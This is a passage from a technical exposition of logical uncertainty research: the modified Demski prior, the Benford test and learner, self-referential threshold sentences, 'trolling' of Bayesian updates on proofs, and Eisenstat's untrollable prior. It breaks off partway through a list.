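The post of 14 August left open whether a uniformly coherent predictor exists. Nine days later Garrabrant published a proof, due mainly to Benya Fallenstein, that one does. The predictor is a modified Demski prior that draws programs instead of sentences. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, stage n works as follows.

1. Take the first n axioms of PA.
2. Toss coins to produce 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each. Run each string as a program for 2ⁿ steps and read its output as a list of sentences.
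3. Go through the lists in order. Add a list to the sentences kept so far if a limited check finds no contradiction, and otherwise skip the whole list.
4. Let Pₙ(φ) be the chance, over all the coin tosses, that φ is among the sentences kept.

A program can compute this chance exactly by going through every outcome of the tosses, but there are already 2^1,024 outcomes at stage 5, so the predictor is useful only for showing that uniform coherence is possible. As the paper points out, uniform coherence limits the number of stages before a pattern affects the probabilities, but not the running time of each stage.

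The limited check in step 3 rejects a set of sentences if it finds a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols that the set is contradictory. It also rejects a set if it would reject both the set with some sentence added and the set with that sentence's negation added. Because of the second rule, the probability that the process ends up with exactly one of φₙ and its negation tends to 1, even when the process cannot yet prove either.

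To see why Pₙ(κₙ) tends to 1, let w be a 20-bit program that prints κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …. About one random string in a million starts with w. Stage 24 draws 2²⁴ strings, so the chance that none of them starts with w is about e⁻¹⁶, which is less than one in a million. An earlier list can exclude w only by contradicting the sentences w prints. These are all theorems, so such a list also contradicts PA, and at a late enough stage the check will find the contradiction and skip the list. From then on, w's sentences are almost always kept.

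It seems that the original prior could do the same by drawing the single sentence "every sentence that w prints is true", which for this w amounts to "PA is consistent". The difference is that the original prior can also draw the denial, "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the denial is consistent with PA if PA is consistent. With positive probability the process draws the denial first and keeps it, and must then reject "PA is consistent" for good. The resulting theory still eventually contains every κₙ, along with the claim that a contradiction exists somewhere. But until the approximation finds a proof of κₙ, nothing in that theory supports κₙ.

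In the modified prior, the process can keep both w and a program that prints "PA is inconsistent", because that program's output is consistent with any finite number of the sentences κₙ.

This argument, which uses no diagonal sentence about the predictor, shows only that the proof for the modified prior does not carry over to the original prior. Refuting the original prior would require a sequence on which its approximation breaks one of the axioms. The sequence κₙ is a natural candidate, since a run that has kept "PA is inconsistent" may well draw the negation of κₙ before κₙ itself. But a proof would have to account for all the other sentences that the run might draw first.

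The modified prior may also handle simple statistics poorly. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, with a new symbol added to the language of PA to record the tosses. After 1,000 tosses, programs that predict every toss have lost most of their weight, because most of them have made a mistake. For a good mixture of these programs, the loss is about 880 bits. A program that predicts only the 1,000th toss cannot have been wrong yet, and its weight is reduced by little more than the 10 bits or so needed to describe the number 1,000. Such programs therefore dominate the prediction, although they make no use of the earlier tosses.

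*Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* later withdrew part of this argument. The argument works if we add the observed tosses to PA as axioms, but not if we update on them by Bayes' theorem. In a Bayesian update, only theories that contain all the observed tosses count. If a program leaves out those tosses, later draws have to get them right by chance, so the omission gives no advantage.

### The Benford test and the Benford learner

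Uniform coherence does not require a predictor to assign probability 1/10 to "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7". Garrabrant and colleagues admit this gap and say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent predictor to give such answers. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from this second problem instead.

Benford's law gives the frequencies of first digits in many collections of numbers, and mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 obey it. The fraction that start with a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. Six of the first 20, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, start with a 1. The sequence 3↑ⁿ3 consists of powers of 3 and grows extremely fast. Its first two members are 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and the height of the tower is the second member. Probably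 nobody will ever know its first digit. Anyone who must quickly give a probability that it is a 1 can hardly do better than 0.30103.

A predictor passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tend to log₁₀ 2 while it runs within a time limit. It could pass by having that number hard-coded. The generalised test rules this out by requiring the predictor to learn p on *every* sequence of decidable sentences that looks like the tosses of a coin with probability p of landing "true".

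To define "looks like", the paper lets a critic choose any program W that picks out some of the sentences within a time limit. Let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that W picks. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up,

|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits. The right-hand side shrinks at the rate at which the averages of real coin tosses settle down. The factor K(W) is necessary because someone who can try many long programs will find some that pick out mostly true sentences by luck. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, prove that real coin tosses satisfy the definition with probability 1. That the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 satisfy it is a conjecture.

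The algorithm that passes the generalised test is the Benford learner. It works with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and numbers all sentences. To answer the Nth sentence, it looks for a reference class, in the way an insurer classes a driver with others of the same age. A program X represents the class and must accept N. A second program Y, which also accepts N, picks out a subsequence to test the class. The learner takes sentences that both programs accept and counts the first Q of them, stopping at the first one that it cannot decide in time. If F is the share of true sentences among these Q, a candidate answer P has the score

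max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

A low score means the class has a short description and a record close to P, even on the subsequence. For each P and each Y, the learner finds the lowest score over all X. For each P, it then takes the highest of these scores over all Y, and it outputs the P for which this value is lowest.

On an irreducible pattern, the true p always has a bounded score. Any answer that stays a fixed distance from p has a score that grows without limit as the record gets longer, so the learner's answers converge to p.

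The Benford learner is not designed to be coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues test it on a sentence ψ by querying ψ, not-not-ψ, and so on, adding more pairs of negations. The answers tend to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is refutable, but they may not converge if ψ is undecidable. One question in the preprint is whether a single program could pass the generalised test and also converge to a coherent assignment.

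*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains why this is difficult although the two demands do not conflict. The Benford test concerns only decidable sentences, while the choice of a coherent assignment matters only for undecidable ones. But no program can tell which sentences are undecidable, so we cannot simply use one predictor for each kind. (The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, published in September 2016, meets both demands.)

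### Garrabrant's self-reference test

On 24 August 2015 Garrabrant proposed another test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. It uses the two kinds of program described earlier for predictors that toss coins. One kind outputs the opposite of each guess, and the other outputs bits that correspond to threshold sentences. In both cases the predictor passes if its probabilities tend to 1/2, which is the most accurate answer available.

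Garrabrant judged, without proof, that the Benford learner "very likely" fails, because it recognises patterns by a fixed procedure and isn't designed to maximise its accuracy. But the learner passes the generalised Benford test, which settles one case. Suppose its own threshold sentences formed an irreducible pattern with probability p. Its answers on them would then converge to p. If p were below 1/2, the answers would eventually stay below 1/2, so all later sentences would be true and the share of true sentences would tend to 1. If p were above 1/2, the share would tend to 0. Both contradict the assumption, so p would have to be 1/2, and the learner would pass. It can therefore fail only if its threshold sentences do not look like coin tosses.

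A much simpler program shows how that can happen. It answers each threshold sentence with the fraction of those it has already checked that were true, or with 1/2 if it has checked none. If it can check each sentence right after answering it, its answers are 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, which tend to 1/2.

Checking a sentence takes time, however, because it means running the predictor. Suppose that at sentence N the program has the results of only the first √N sentences, rounded down, and that it answers 1/2 on the first ten, which makes them false. Most of the results it has are then false, so it answers below 1/2, and every sentence from the 11th to the 399th is true. From the 400th sentence, it answers 1/2 or more, so the sentences are false. Its answer has risen to 0.975 by the time it has checked the first 399. It next answers below 1/2 at sentence 606,841, when fewer than one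 in a thousand of all the sentences so far have been true. Its answers keep swinging between near 0 and near 1.

The Benford learner is more sophisticated, but it also relies on a record that lags far behind the sentence it is evaluating. Even without a delay, it might not settle at 1/2, because the sentences in the undelayed example alternate between false and true, and a short program can pick out the true ones.

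### What uniform coherence requires on threshold sentences

Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the threshold sentences for a uniformly coherent predictor, so that λₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(λₙ) is below 1/2. A program can write these sentences down quickly, so the axioms apply. Exactly one of λₙ, its negation and ⊥ is true, so Pₙ(λₙ) + Pₙ(not λₙ) tends to 1. In the long run, this excludes the incoherent pair 0.5 and 1 that Caie's rule gives.

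The axioms also prevent the answers from all falling on the same side of 1/2. If the predictor answered below 1/2 at every stage, every λₙ would be a theorem, and Pₙ(λₙ) would have to tend to 1, which is impossible if it stays below 1/2. If it answered 1/2 or more at every stage, every negation would be a theorem, and Pₙ(λₙ) would have to tend to 0, which is also impossible. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to every threshold sentence therefore cannot be uniformly coherent, even though it has the smallest possible loss on those sentences.

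The same holds for any infinite set of stages that a fast program can recognise, such as the even numbers. Suppose the predictor answered below 1/2 at every even stage. Let φₙ be λₙ when n is even and "0 = 0" when n is odd. Every φₙ would be a theorem, so the answers at even stages would have to tend to 1. The answers must therefore keep crossing 1/2, and no fast program can predict when, even for part of the sequence.

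The axioms allow a predictor to be certain and wrong about every threshold sentence, so they do not limit how far its probabilities can lie from 1/2. A small change to the modified Demski prior gives an example. Stage n runs the first 2ⁿ programs in a fixed list of all programs, instead of drawing programs at random. The predictor outputs 1 if φ is among the sentences kept and 0 otherwise. This predictor is uniformly coherent if PA is consistent, for the following reasons.

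- Each program on the list is eventually either always kept or always skipped, because the check finds every contradiction at some stage and never rejects a consistent set. A program that prints only theorems is eventually always kept. So Pₙ(φₙ) is 1 from some stage on if the φₙ are theorems that a program can write down quickly, and Pₙ(⊥) is 0.
- If PA proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then at late enough stages that fact is among the sentences kept, along with each of the three sentences or its negation. The check allows no short contradiction, so exactly one of the three gets probability 1.
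- If PA proves φₙ → φₙ₊₁ for every n, then in the theory built in the limit the φₙ are either all false or all true from some point on. A program that prints the true ones from that point on, or all the negations, is on the list and eventually always kept. So Pₙ(φₙ) settles at 1 or 0.

This predictor outputs only 0 and 1, so its squared error is 1 on every threshold sentence, four times the minimum. For the same reason, it fails the generalised Benford test on any pattern with p strictly between 0 and 1. Uniform coherence constrains how the probabilities of related sentences fit together, but an assignment can satisfy it and still be overconfident.

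We cannot strengthen the axioms by requiring Pₙ(φₙ) to approach the truth value of φₙ, 1 or 0, along every computable sequence of decidable sentences, because every predictor's error on the threshold sentence λₙ is at least 1/2. This is true even if we limit the requirement to sequences that a program can write down quickly. Uniform coherence avoids the refutation because it requires the probabilities to tend to 1 only when *all* the sentences in a sequence are theorems, and no fast program can pick out the true threshold sentences.

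### A predictor that copies its own guesses

Before the Benford learner, Garrabrant tried a more obvious design, modelled on Solomonoff induction and described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. It was meant to predict the Nth bit that a slow program E will output. The predictor runs E for as long as the time limit allows, which gives it the first few bits. It then draws random programs, with short ones more likely, until it finds a fast one that outputs all those bits correctly, and uses that program's output for bit N as its prediction. The programs may make random choices, so one that outputs bits with good probabilities is more likely to match the known bits.

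Garrabrant then found a sequence on which this fails. Let f(n) be a bit that takes time 2ⁿ to compute and looks to any faster program like the toss of a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. Let E output f(n) at even positions n. At each odd position 2k + 1, let E output 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) is 1, and 0 otherwise. The predictor has time n² for position n.

At an even position, 1/3 is the right probability for a 1. At an odd position it is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, the chance that exactly one of two such coins gives 1. Position 10ᵏ is even, and a program that reaches it has already guessed the bit at position 2k + 1 and now has enough time to compute f(2k + 1). The bits at these two positions are equal if f(2k + 1) is 0 and opposite if it is 1. The program can therefore copy or reverse its old guess, and the new guess is right whenever the old one was.

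The method rewards this because it keeps only programs that get *every* bit right. A program that copies or reverses its earlier guess takes no new risk at position 10ᵏ. A program that guesses 1 there with probability 1/3, as it should, is right with probability only 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the bit. Its weight relative to the programs that copy or reverse typically falls by almost half at each power of 10, and is about three millionths after 20 powers. The programs that copy or reverse therefore come to dominate the predictions. Their earlier guess was 1 with probability 4/9, so they guess 1 at position 10ᵏ with probability 4/9 if they copy it and 5/9 if they reverse it. The right probability is still 1/3, because a guess made before anyone could compute f(2k + 1) is no evidence about f(10ᵏ).

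E does not refer to the predictor, so this failure has nothing to do with self-reference. Demski found a gap in an earlier version of the example, and Garrabrant fixed it by limiting the questions to two kinds. According to the comments on the same post, the failure on the full list of sentences remained unproved. Garrabrant also suspected that any method must fail if it scores programs by their correct answers and then samples them according to score and length.

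*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* also describes one possible repair, which is to guess all the earlier bits again with the same computing time as the current bit, so that no guess has to agree with a guess made from less computation. Garrabrant had no positive results about it.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, describe a more general difficulty with judging predictors by their total score. Someone tosses a fair coin, and forecasters predict the result once. They predict the second toss ten times before they see it, the third a hundred times, and so on. A forecaster who always answers 1/2 does as well as possible, and a gambler who is always certain of heads does worse on average. But whenever the latest toss lands heads, the gambler's total error is at most a tenth of the maximum, while the forecaster's is a quarter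 of it. The gambler therefore has the lower total error about half the time, however long the contest lasts.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sequence of predictions in which each prediction was made after the previous result was known. The gambler can then bet on each coin only once and permanently falls behind. EvOp converges to the best possible predictions on any subsequence where one of its forecasters already makes them, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

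Garrabrant thought the Solomonoff-inspired predictor, unlike the Benford learner, might pass the self-reference test, but he had not checked. If both guesses are right, each predictor passes the test that the other fails.

| Proposal | Failure or gap | Argument that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence in the limit | Allows any answer to a theorem until the predictor finds a proof | Changing one answer at each stage |
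| Demski prior | Gives simple cases about 0.5 when 90% of all cases are true | Statistical example, with the 90% as an axiom |
| Demski prior | No proof that its approximation is uniformly coherent | A consistent sentence that denies a true generalisation |
| Modified Demski prior | Does not learn a 30% coin if the tosses are axioms | Sketch comparing the weights of programs |
| Uniform coherence | Allows certainty and error on every threshold sentence | Diagonal sentences and a predictor that outputs only 0 and 1 |
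| Truth in the limit along every computable sequence | No predictor can achieve it | Diagonal sentences |
| Benford learner | May not converge on undecidable sentences | No known guarantee |
| Benford learner | Very likely fails the self-reference test | Diagonal program, without a proof |
| Solomonoff-inspired predictor | Answers 4/9 or 5/9 where 1/3 is right | A sequence that does not refer to the predictor |

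## Refuting Bayesian updating on proofs

The predictors tested so far recompute their probabilities at every stage. A Bayesian would instead start with a fixed prior and update it whenever somebody proves a theorem, treating the theorem like any other evidence. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds a philosophical theory of this kind on Hacking's ideas. The theory allows people to be ignorant of logical facts and describes how they should change their credences when they learn one.

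A logical predictor could start with a prior that is coherent only in ways a program can check, then gain the rest of its coherence by updating on theorems. Demski and Garrabrant report that this fails because the beliefs swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates. The short proof needs only a diagonal sentence about a conditional probability.

### A prior that obeys truth tables

A prior is propositionally coherent if it obeys the rules of coherence as far as we can check them with truth tables. Such a prior gives "x or not x" probability 1, and its probabilities for "x and y" and "x and not y" add up to its probability for x. But it may give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 1/2, because no truth table shows that it is true.

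The simplest example is the coin-toss prior, which treats every sentence not built from shorter sentences with "and", "or", "not" or "implies" as an independent fair coin toss. The probability of any sentence is then the fraction of rows in its truth table where it is true. This prior assigns 1/2 to Goldbach's conjecture and 1/4 to "Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1 + 1 = 2".

When somebody proves a theorem y, the predictor replaces its probability P(s) for each sentence s with

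P(s | y) = P(s and y) / P(y).

Every propositionally coherent prior becomes certain of B after updating on A and on "A implies B", so it meets the weaker requirement that Mercier and colleagues suggest in place of coherence.

We also need the prior to give a positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. Otherwise the predictor might have to divide by 0 or rule out a sentence that nobody can disprove. The coin-toss prior meets this condition too. After updating on a theorem, the probabilities are still computable and propositionally coherent. They are also still positive for every sentence that PA does not refute, because adding a theorem to such a sentence cannot make it refutable. Any method a critic can use against the prior therefore still works after any number of updates.

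### Halving the odds

Let x be the sentence "PA is consistent", which has probability 1/2 under the coin-toss prior. Suppose somebody announces the theorem "x implies 1 + 1 = 2". This should not change the probability of x, since every sentence implies that 1 + 1 = 2. But the predictor has four equally likely cases, depending on whether x is true and whether 1 + 1 = 2 is true, and the announcement rules out the case in which x is true and 1 + 1 = 2 is false. Only one of the three remaining cases has x true, so the probability of x falls to 1/3 and its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. If the next announcement is "x implies 1 + 2 = 3", the odds fall to 1:4.

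A better prior would already know that 1 + 1 = 2, and this announcement wouldn't affect it. Against a better prior, the critic needs a better theorem. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence t such that

PA proves: t ↔ P(t | x) ≤ 1/2.

Since P is a program, PA decides the right-hand side.

- If P(t | x) is at most 1/2, then t is a theorem. Let y be t.
- If P(t | x) is more than 1/2, then "not t" is a theorem, and propositional coherence makes P(not t | x) less than 1/2. Let y be "not t".

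In both cases y is a theorem and P(y | x) is at most 1/2. The critic finds out which case applies by running the predictor. (The original argument, which is mainly Garrabrant's, gets y from the recursive inseparability of the provable and refutable sentences, without writing it down.)

The critic then announces "x implies y", which is a theorem because y is. After the update, the probability of x is P(x and y) / P(x implies y). The probability of "not x" is P(not x) / P(x implies y), since "x implies y" holds automatically when x is false. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds of x:

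P(x and y) / P(not x) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(not x).

So the announcement multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x), which is at most 1/2. Ten announcements, each with a new diagonal sentence about the latest probabilities, reduce even odds to at most 1 to 1,024, and twenty reduce them to less than one in a million. A predictor that starts out 90% sure of x (odds of 9 to 1) is less than 0.9% sure after ten announcements. If the program can only approximate P, the critic writes t about a good approximation, and the factor is at most slightly more than 1/2.

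Each step follows a pattern of reasoning that is often sensible. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Someone who finds this incredible may reasonably lose some confidence in the axiom. The predictor treats "x implies y" the same way, but here y is true, and the predictor assigns it a low probability only because it hasn't yet received a proof.

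### Endless oscillation

If the predictor later learns y, "x implies y" no longer lowers the probability of x. A truth table shows that y entails "x implies y", so the probability of x becomes what it would have been after learning y alone, which is 1/2 again for the coin-toss prior. The same happens if the predictor learns "not x implies y" after "x implies y", since the two together are equivalent to y. The critic succeeds by announcing the implications first and withholding the theorems that would make them uninformative.

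To raise the probability of x, the critic applies the same trick to "not x". The critic finds a theorem y with P(y | not x) at most 1/2 and announces "not x implies y", which at least doubles the odds of x. If the odds of x start at 1 to 1,024, twenty such announcements raise them to at least 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose x is undecidable and consider the following procedure, which the critic repeats for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

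1. Halve the odds of x until its probability is below 1/2ᵏ.
2. Double them until its probability is above 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
3. Announce the kth theorem on a list of all theorems of PA.

Every round ends after finitely many announcements, because no theorem can move the probability of an undecidable x to 0 or 1. The announcements are all true and eventually include every theorem, yet the predictor's probability for x comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. This adversarial proof order is known in the literature as trolling.

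The critic doesn't need to know whether x is decidable, so the halving works on theorems as well. A predictor may therefore give a theorem a probability of one in a million for as long as the critic withholds the proof. This matters even if one doesn't care much about the probabilities a predictor gives undecidable sentences.

### Updating on provability

Demski wanted predictors to be Bayesian about proofs because of a problem with planning. *naturalistic logical updates*, the post in which he set out the design, starts from a puzzle about the millionth binary digit of pi. A nearly infallible being called Omega commits itself to a deal before knowing the digit. If the digit is 0, Omega asks you for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had the digit been 0. Before you know the digit, you would want to be someone who pays, but once you have proved that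 it is 0, you would rather keep the $100. An agent that keeps proving theorems therefore changes its plans in ways its earlier self would not approve of.

Demski's remedy was to plan with a prior that leaves the digit uncertain, designed so that conditioning on a proof gives the beliefs the agent will have once it sees the proof. He also wanted a proof to count equally whether it came from the agent's own theorem prover or from another computer running the same logic. So the agent should condition on the fact that PA proves y, written □y, rather than on y itself.

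His prior draws sentences at random, like the Demski prior of 2012, but keeps a sentence if it is consistent with the earlier ones according to a logic called GLS. This logic contains the laws that truth tables can check, general facts about provability (for example, that if PA proves both x and "x implies y", then it proves y), and the principle that whatever PA proves is true. A program can decide what follows in GLS, so the prior is computable. Conditioning on □y gives y probability 1. He concedes that the prior is not uniformly coherent, and that nobody had shown that its probabilities converge as the agent updates.

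Demski then showed that a critic can prevent them from converging. The critic works on the sentence ◊x, which states that PA does not refute x, and builds a sentence t such that

PA proves: t ↔ P(□(x implies t) | ◊x) ≤ 1/2.

If this probability is at most 1/2, then t is a theorem, and we let y be t. If it is more than 1/2, then "not t" is a theorem. PA cannot prove both "x implies t" and "x implies not t" without refuting x. So, given ◊x, the probability that PA proves "x implies not t" is less than 1/2, and we let y be "not t".

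The critic now reveals that PA proves "x implies y". If PA refutes x, it proves that x implies anything, so this news rules out none of the cases where ◊x is false. It does rule out cases that make up at least half of the probability of ◊x, so the odds of ◊x at least halve. GLS assumes that PA proves only truths, so x implies ◊x, and the probability of x cannot exceed that of ◊x. The probability of x therefore falls too.

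Updating on provability restricts the critic a little. To lower the probability of x in this way, the critic needs an agent that thinks PA might refute x, and to raise it, one that thinks PA might prove x. The trick doesn't work on x if the agent is certain that x is undecidable. But the agent can't become certain of this for every undecidable sentence. If for every sentence it eventually ruled out either a proof or a refutation, we could wait to see which it ruled out and use that to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. So there are some sentences whose probability the critic will always be able to move in either direction.

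This was a setback for hopes of getting uniform coherence from Bayesian updates. A uniformly coherent predictor's probability for each sentence must converge. If the predictor gets its probabilities from Bayesian updates on proofs, whether they converge depends on the order of the proofs, so a proof of uniform coherence would have to assume something about that order. Earlier results on logical uncertainty had needed few assumptions about the theorem prover. Demski's theorem does not rule out a large class of harmless orders, and he called the result concerning but not yet totally damning.

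He later gave up part of the argument that led him to the design. An agent can trust the beliefs of its later self without knowing what they will be. Its plans are then the ones the later self would endorse, even if its present conditional probabilities differ from the later self's beliefs. They have to match only if the agent can foresee exactly how its later self will respond to a proof, and a later self with more time to compute may respond in ways the agent cannot foresee.

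### A plain list of theorems has the same effect

So far the critic has had to run the predictor in order to choose each theorem. A follow-up result of Demski's shows that this is unnecessary. Let y₁, y₂, y₃, … be all the theorems of PA in the order in which some program prints them, and let the critic announce "x implies y₁", "x implies y₂" and so on down the list. After n announcements, the odds of x are its original odds multiplied by

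P(y₁ and y₂ and … and yₙ | x).

For the coin-toss prior, this factor halves with each theorem that has its own coin, so it tends to 0. It also tends to 0 for every other computable, propositionally coherent prior.

Suppose the factor fell towards some limit c greater than 0. Choose an n for which it is already below 1.5c. For any sentence s, we can then compute the probability, given x, that s and the first n theorems are all true. If s is a theorem, it is on the list of theorems, so this probability is at least c. If s is refutable, "not s" is on the list, so the probability that "not s" and the first n theorems are all true is at least c, which leaves less than 0.5c for s. A program could therefore tell theorems from refutable sentences by comparing the computed probability with a fixed fraction between 0.5c and c. No program can do that, so the factor must tend to 0.

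Demski and Garrabrant give the same explanation for the oscillation when they write that the prior contains no correct hypothesis. A correct hypothesis would make all the theorems true together, and a computable prior assigns probability 0 to that. Bayesian updating usually works well when the truth starts with positive probability, because evidence then shifts weight towards it, but updating can't raise a probability of 0.

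Predicting the announcements doesn't protect an agent, even though each one changes its beliefs little once it expects them. Suppose the agent gives the first announcement a probability of 1/2 if x is true, the next 2/3, the next 3/4, and so on. It soon becomes almost certain of each announcement before hearing it. But the product of the first 999 fractions is 1/1,000, so the odds of x fall by a factor of a thousand and continue towards 0. This can happen even if the list comes from a simple, slow program and the agent has enormous computing power. Demski concludes that a designer has to make the prior uncomputable or incoherent, or weaken its ability to predict sequences until it no longer becomes certain of consistent patterns quickly enough.

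The agent is safe if it has already proved y when it hears "x implies y", because it learns nothing new. But then the order in which it finds its own proofs replaces the critic's list.

Putnam's construction needs a new sequence for each predictor, because some program correctly predicts any given computable sequence. The same list of implications, however, defeats all computable priors of this kind. Putnam's predictor only has to guess what comes next, while the Bayesian also has to accept each announcement as a fact about x and the theorems, and fit it into one consistent set of beliefs about them.

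### Garrabrant's theorem on conditional probability

The halving argument has a forerunner that involves no programs. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, considers a function P(s | T) that gives the probability of a sentence s given any consistent theory T. The theory may have infinitely many axioms. Garrabrant asks for three conditions:

- if T proves that exactly one of s₁, …, sₖ is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1;
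- P(s and r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T with r added);
- if s proves every sentence in T, then adding T to another theory R does not lower the probability of s.

The third condition is natural, since confirming consequences of s should not count against s. The theorem is that no function meeting these conditions assigns probability 1 only to sentences that T proves.

For the proof, take a sentence s that pure logic neither proves nor refutes, and start from the empty theory T₀. At each step, choose a sentence r such that the current theory proves neither "s implies r" nor "s implies not r". The probabilities of "s and r" and "s and not r" add up to the probability of s, so at least one of them is at most half the probability of s. If "s and r" is, add "s implies r" to the theory. Otherwise, add "s implies not r". By the same calculation as before, the odds of s at least halve. After n steps,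 they are at most 1/2ⁿ of their original value.

Let T∞ contain everything added at any step. All of these sentences follow from "not s", so by the third condition the probability of "not s" given T∞ is at least as high as at every finite step. The odds of s given T∞ are therefore 0, unless s had probability 0 or 1 from the beginning. But T∞ does not refute s, because the choice of r at every step kept s possible. So for some theory, P is certain of a sentence that the theory does not prove.

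The implications in this argument are hypothetical evidence, chosen to be as unfavourable to s as possible. They need not be theorems of any theory, so the argument also covers functions that no program can compute. But it shows less than the later result in another respect, because nobody has to encounter such evidence. Garrabrant left open whether the theorem holds without the third condition. Charlie Steiner derived that condition from the other two in a comment, but Garrabrant replied that the derivation covers only finite theories, and the step from the finite theories to T∞ needs the infinite case.

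János Kramár raised a different objection in the comments: a good conditional probability need not be able to condition on arbitrary sets of sentences, including sets that no program can list. T∞ is probably such a set, because its construction uses P at every step. Benya Fallenstein replied that we could add a new symbol Q to the language, with no axioms about it, and let s be Q(0) and the successive r's be Q(1), Q(2) and so on. If the probabilities P assigns to sentences about Q are computable, a program can then list T∞, and the objection no longer applies.

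Kramár's point is a good defence of ideal, uncomputable assignments, which can leave probabilities conditional on T∞ undefined. It does not defend a Bayesian program that updates on proofs, because such a program receives theorems of PA one at a time and is designed to condition on all of them.

### Eisenstat's prior

Suppose someone shows you balls from a pit, and all of them are blue. You should conclude that most of the balls in the pit are blue if the person picks them at random, but very little if the person is looking for blue ones. In discussions of Demski's result at MIRI, someone remarked that the manipulated Bayesian ignores this difference, because it updates on each theorem without taking into account why it is shown that theorem now.

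In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes the order of the announcements into account and cannot be manipulated in the same way. Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Like the Demski prior, it builds a sequence of sentences drawn at random from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance, but it rejects a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts the ones drawn before. The new idea is to interpret the sequence as the list of things that the agent will be told, in order. When the agent hears its nth theorem, y, it conditions on the claim that y is the nth sentence in the sequence, rather than on y alone.

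A program can compute these probabilities to any accuracy within a time known in advance. At every step, at least one of x and "not x" still fits, and the next draw has at least a fixed chance of being one that fits. Long runs that decide neither are therefore very rare, and ignoring them adds only a small, known error.

Manipulation stops at a fixed point for a similar reason. However many theorems the agent has heard, the rest of the sequence is still to be drawn, and as long as truth tables don't exclude x, it may be the very next sentence. This has a chance of at least μ(x). In the same way, "not x" has a chance of at least μ(not x) of coming next. So until the announcements settle x,

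μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

A small example shows the difference from the ordinary update. Suppose that almost all draws produce either x or "not x", with a 5% chance each, or one of ten unrelated sentences y₁, …, y₁₀ or their negations, with a 4.5% chance each. The critic announces "x implies y₁" through "x implies y₁₀". Then x becomes true if it is drawn before "not x" and before any of the ten negations, which has a probability of about 0.10. With the coin-toss prior, the ordinary update would lower the probability of x to 1/1,025.

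The probabilities also converge. Take a sentence x with μ(x) = 0.01 and suppose we want its probability to settle to within about 0.02. We choose a finite set Φ that contains x and is large enough that a draw from μ falls outside it with probability below 0.0001. While x is undecided, the next draw is at least 100 times as likely to be x as to be a sentence outside Φ. So the rest of the sequence will almost certainly decide x before any sentence outside Φ comes up, and only the logical relations among the sentences in Φ matter much. These sentences have finitely many truth assignments. Announcements can rule out assignments but never restore them, so eventually they rule out no more. From then on, announcements hardly change the probability of x.

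The limit therefore depends only on which sentences the agent eventually hears, not on their order. If it hears all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent with PA.

The earlier refutation does not apply, because "y is the nth thing I hear" contains more information than y. The agent now reasons about what it is likely to hear next as well as which combinations of truths are possible, and these expectations determine how much an announcement can count against x.

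### What Eisenstat's prior gives up

The bounds are weak for most sentences. Since the chances μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. If neither a sentence nor its negation is among these, the bounds allow its probability to range from below 1% to above 99%. If each extra bit of length halves a sentence's chance under μ, a sentence of 100 bits may have a chance of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the guarantee has no practical value. Convergence ensures that big swings eventually stop, but does not usefully limit their number.

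The choice of which sentences to protect is also arbitrary. An axiom scheme or a proof by induction involves infinitely many sentences that differ only in a number, and it seems natural to treat them alike, but the prior can protect only finitely many of them to any given degree.

More seriously, updating this prior does not pick up hidden regularities. Apart from what truth tables exclude, the prior treats every new sentence as a draw from the same distribution μ, whatever came before. Suppose the first thousand sentences on a list are all announced to be true, and truth tables find no connection between the sentences on the list. If μ treats each sentence and its negation alike, the prior still assigns the next one a probability of 1/2. Checking even numbers would not change the probability it assigns to Goldbach's conjecture, and it would fail the generalised Benford test. Updating also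 cannot detect that a critic is announcing only implications that count against x, because the prior treats the next announcement as an ordinary draw however many suspicious ones came before.

One attempt to improve on this draws random programs as well as sentences. Each program is a proposed rule about which sentences may follow which. The process discards a program if it exceeds its time limit, rejects what the agent has already heard, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. A rule that is always right stays in the pool while rules that contradict it drop out, so the agent should come to rely on true regularities. The design is only a sketch, and one difficulty is that some rules eventually leave no permissible continuation. The prior then assigns probability close to 1 to such a rule lapsing later, even if the rule is always true.

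### A listener who trusts the speaker

In 2020 Demski argued that the trouble with richer models of this kind is general. He considered a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker and asked for four things:

- a program can compute the listener's probabilities;
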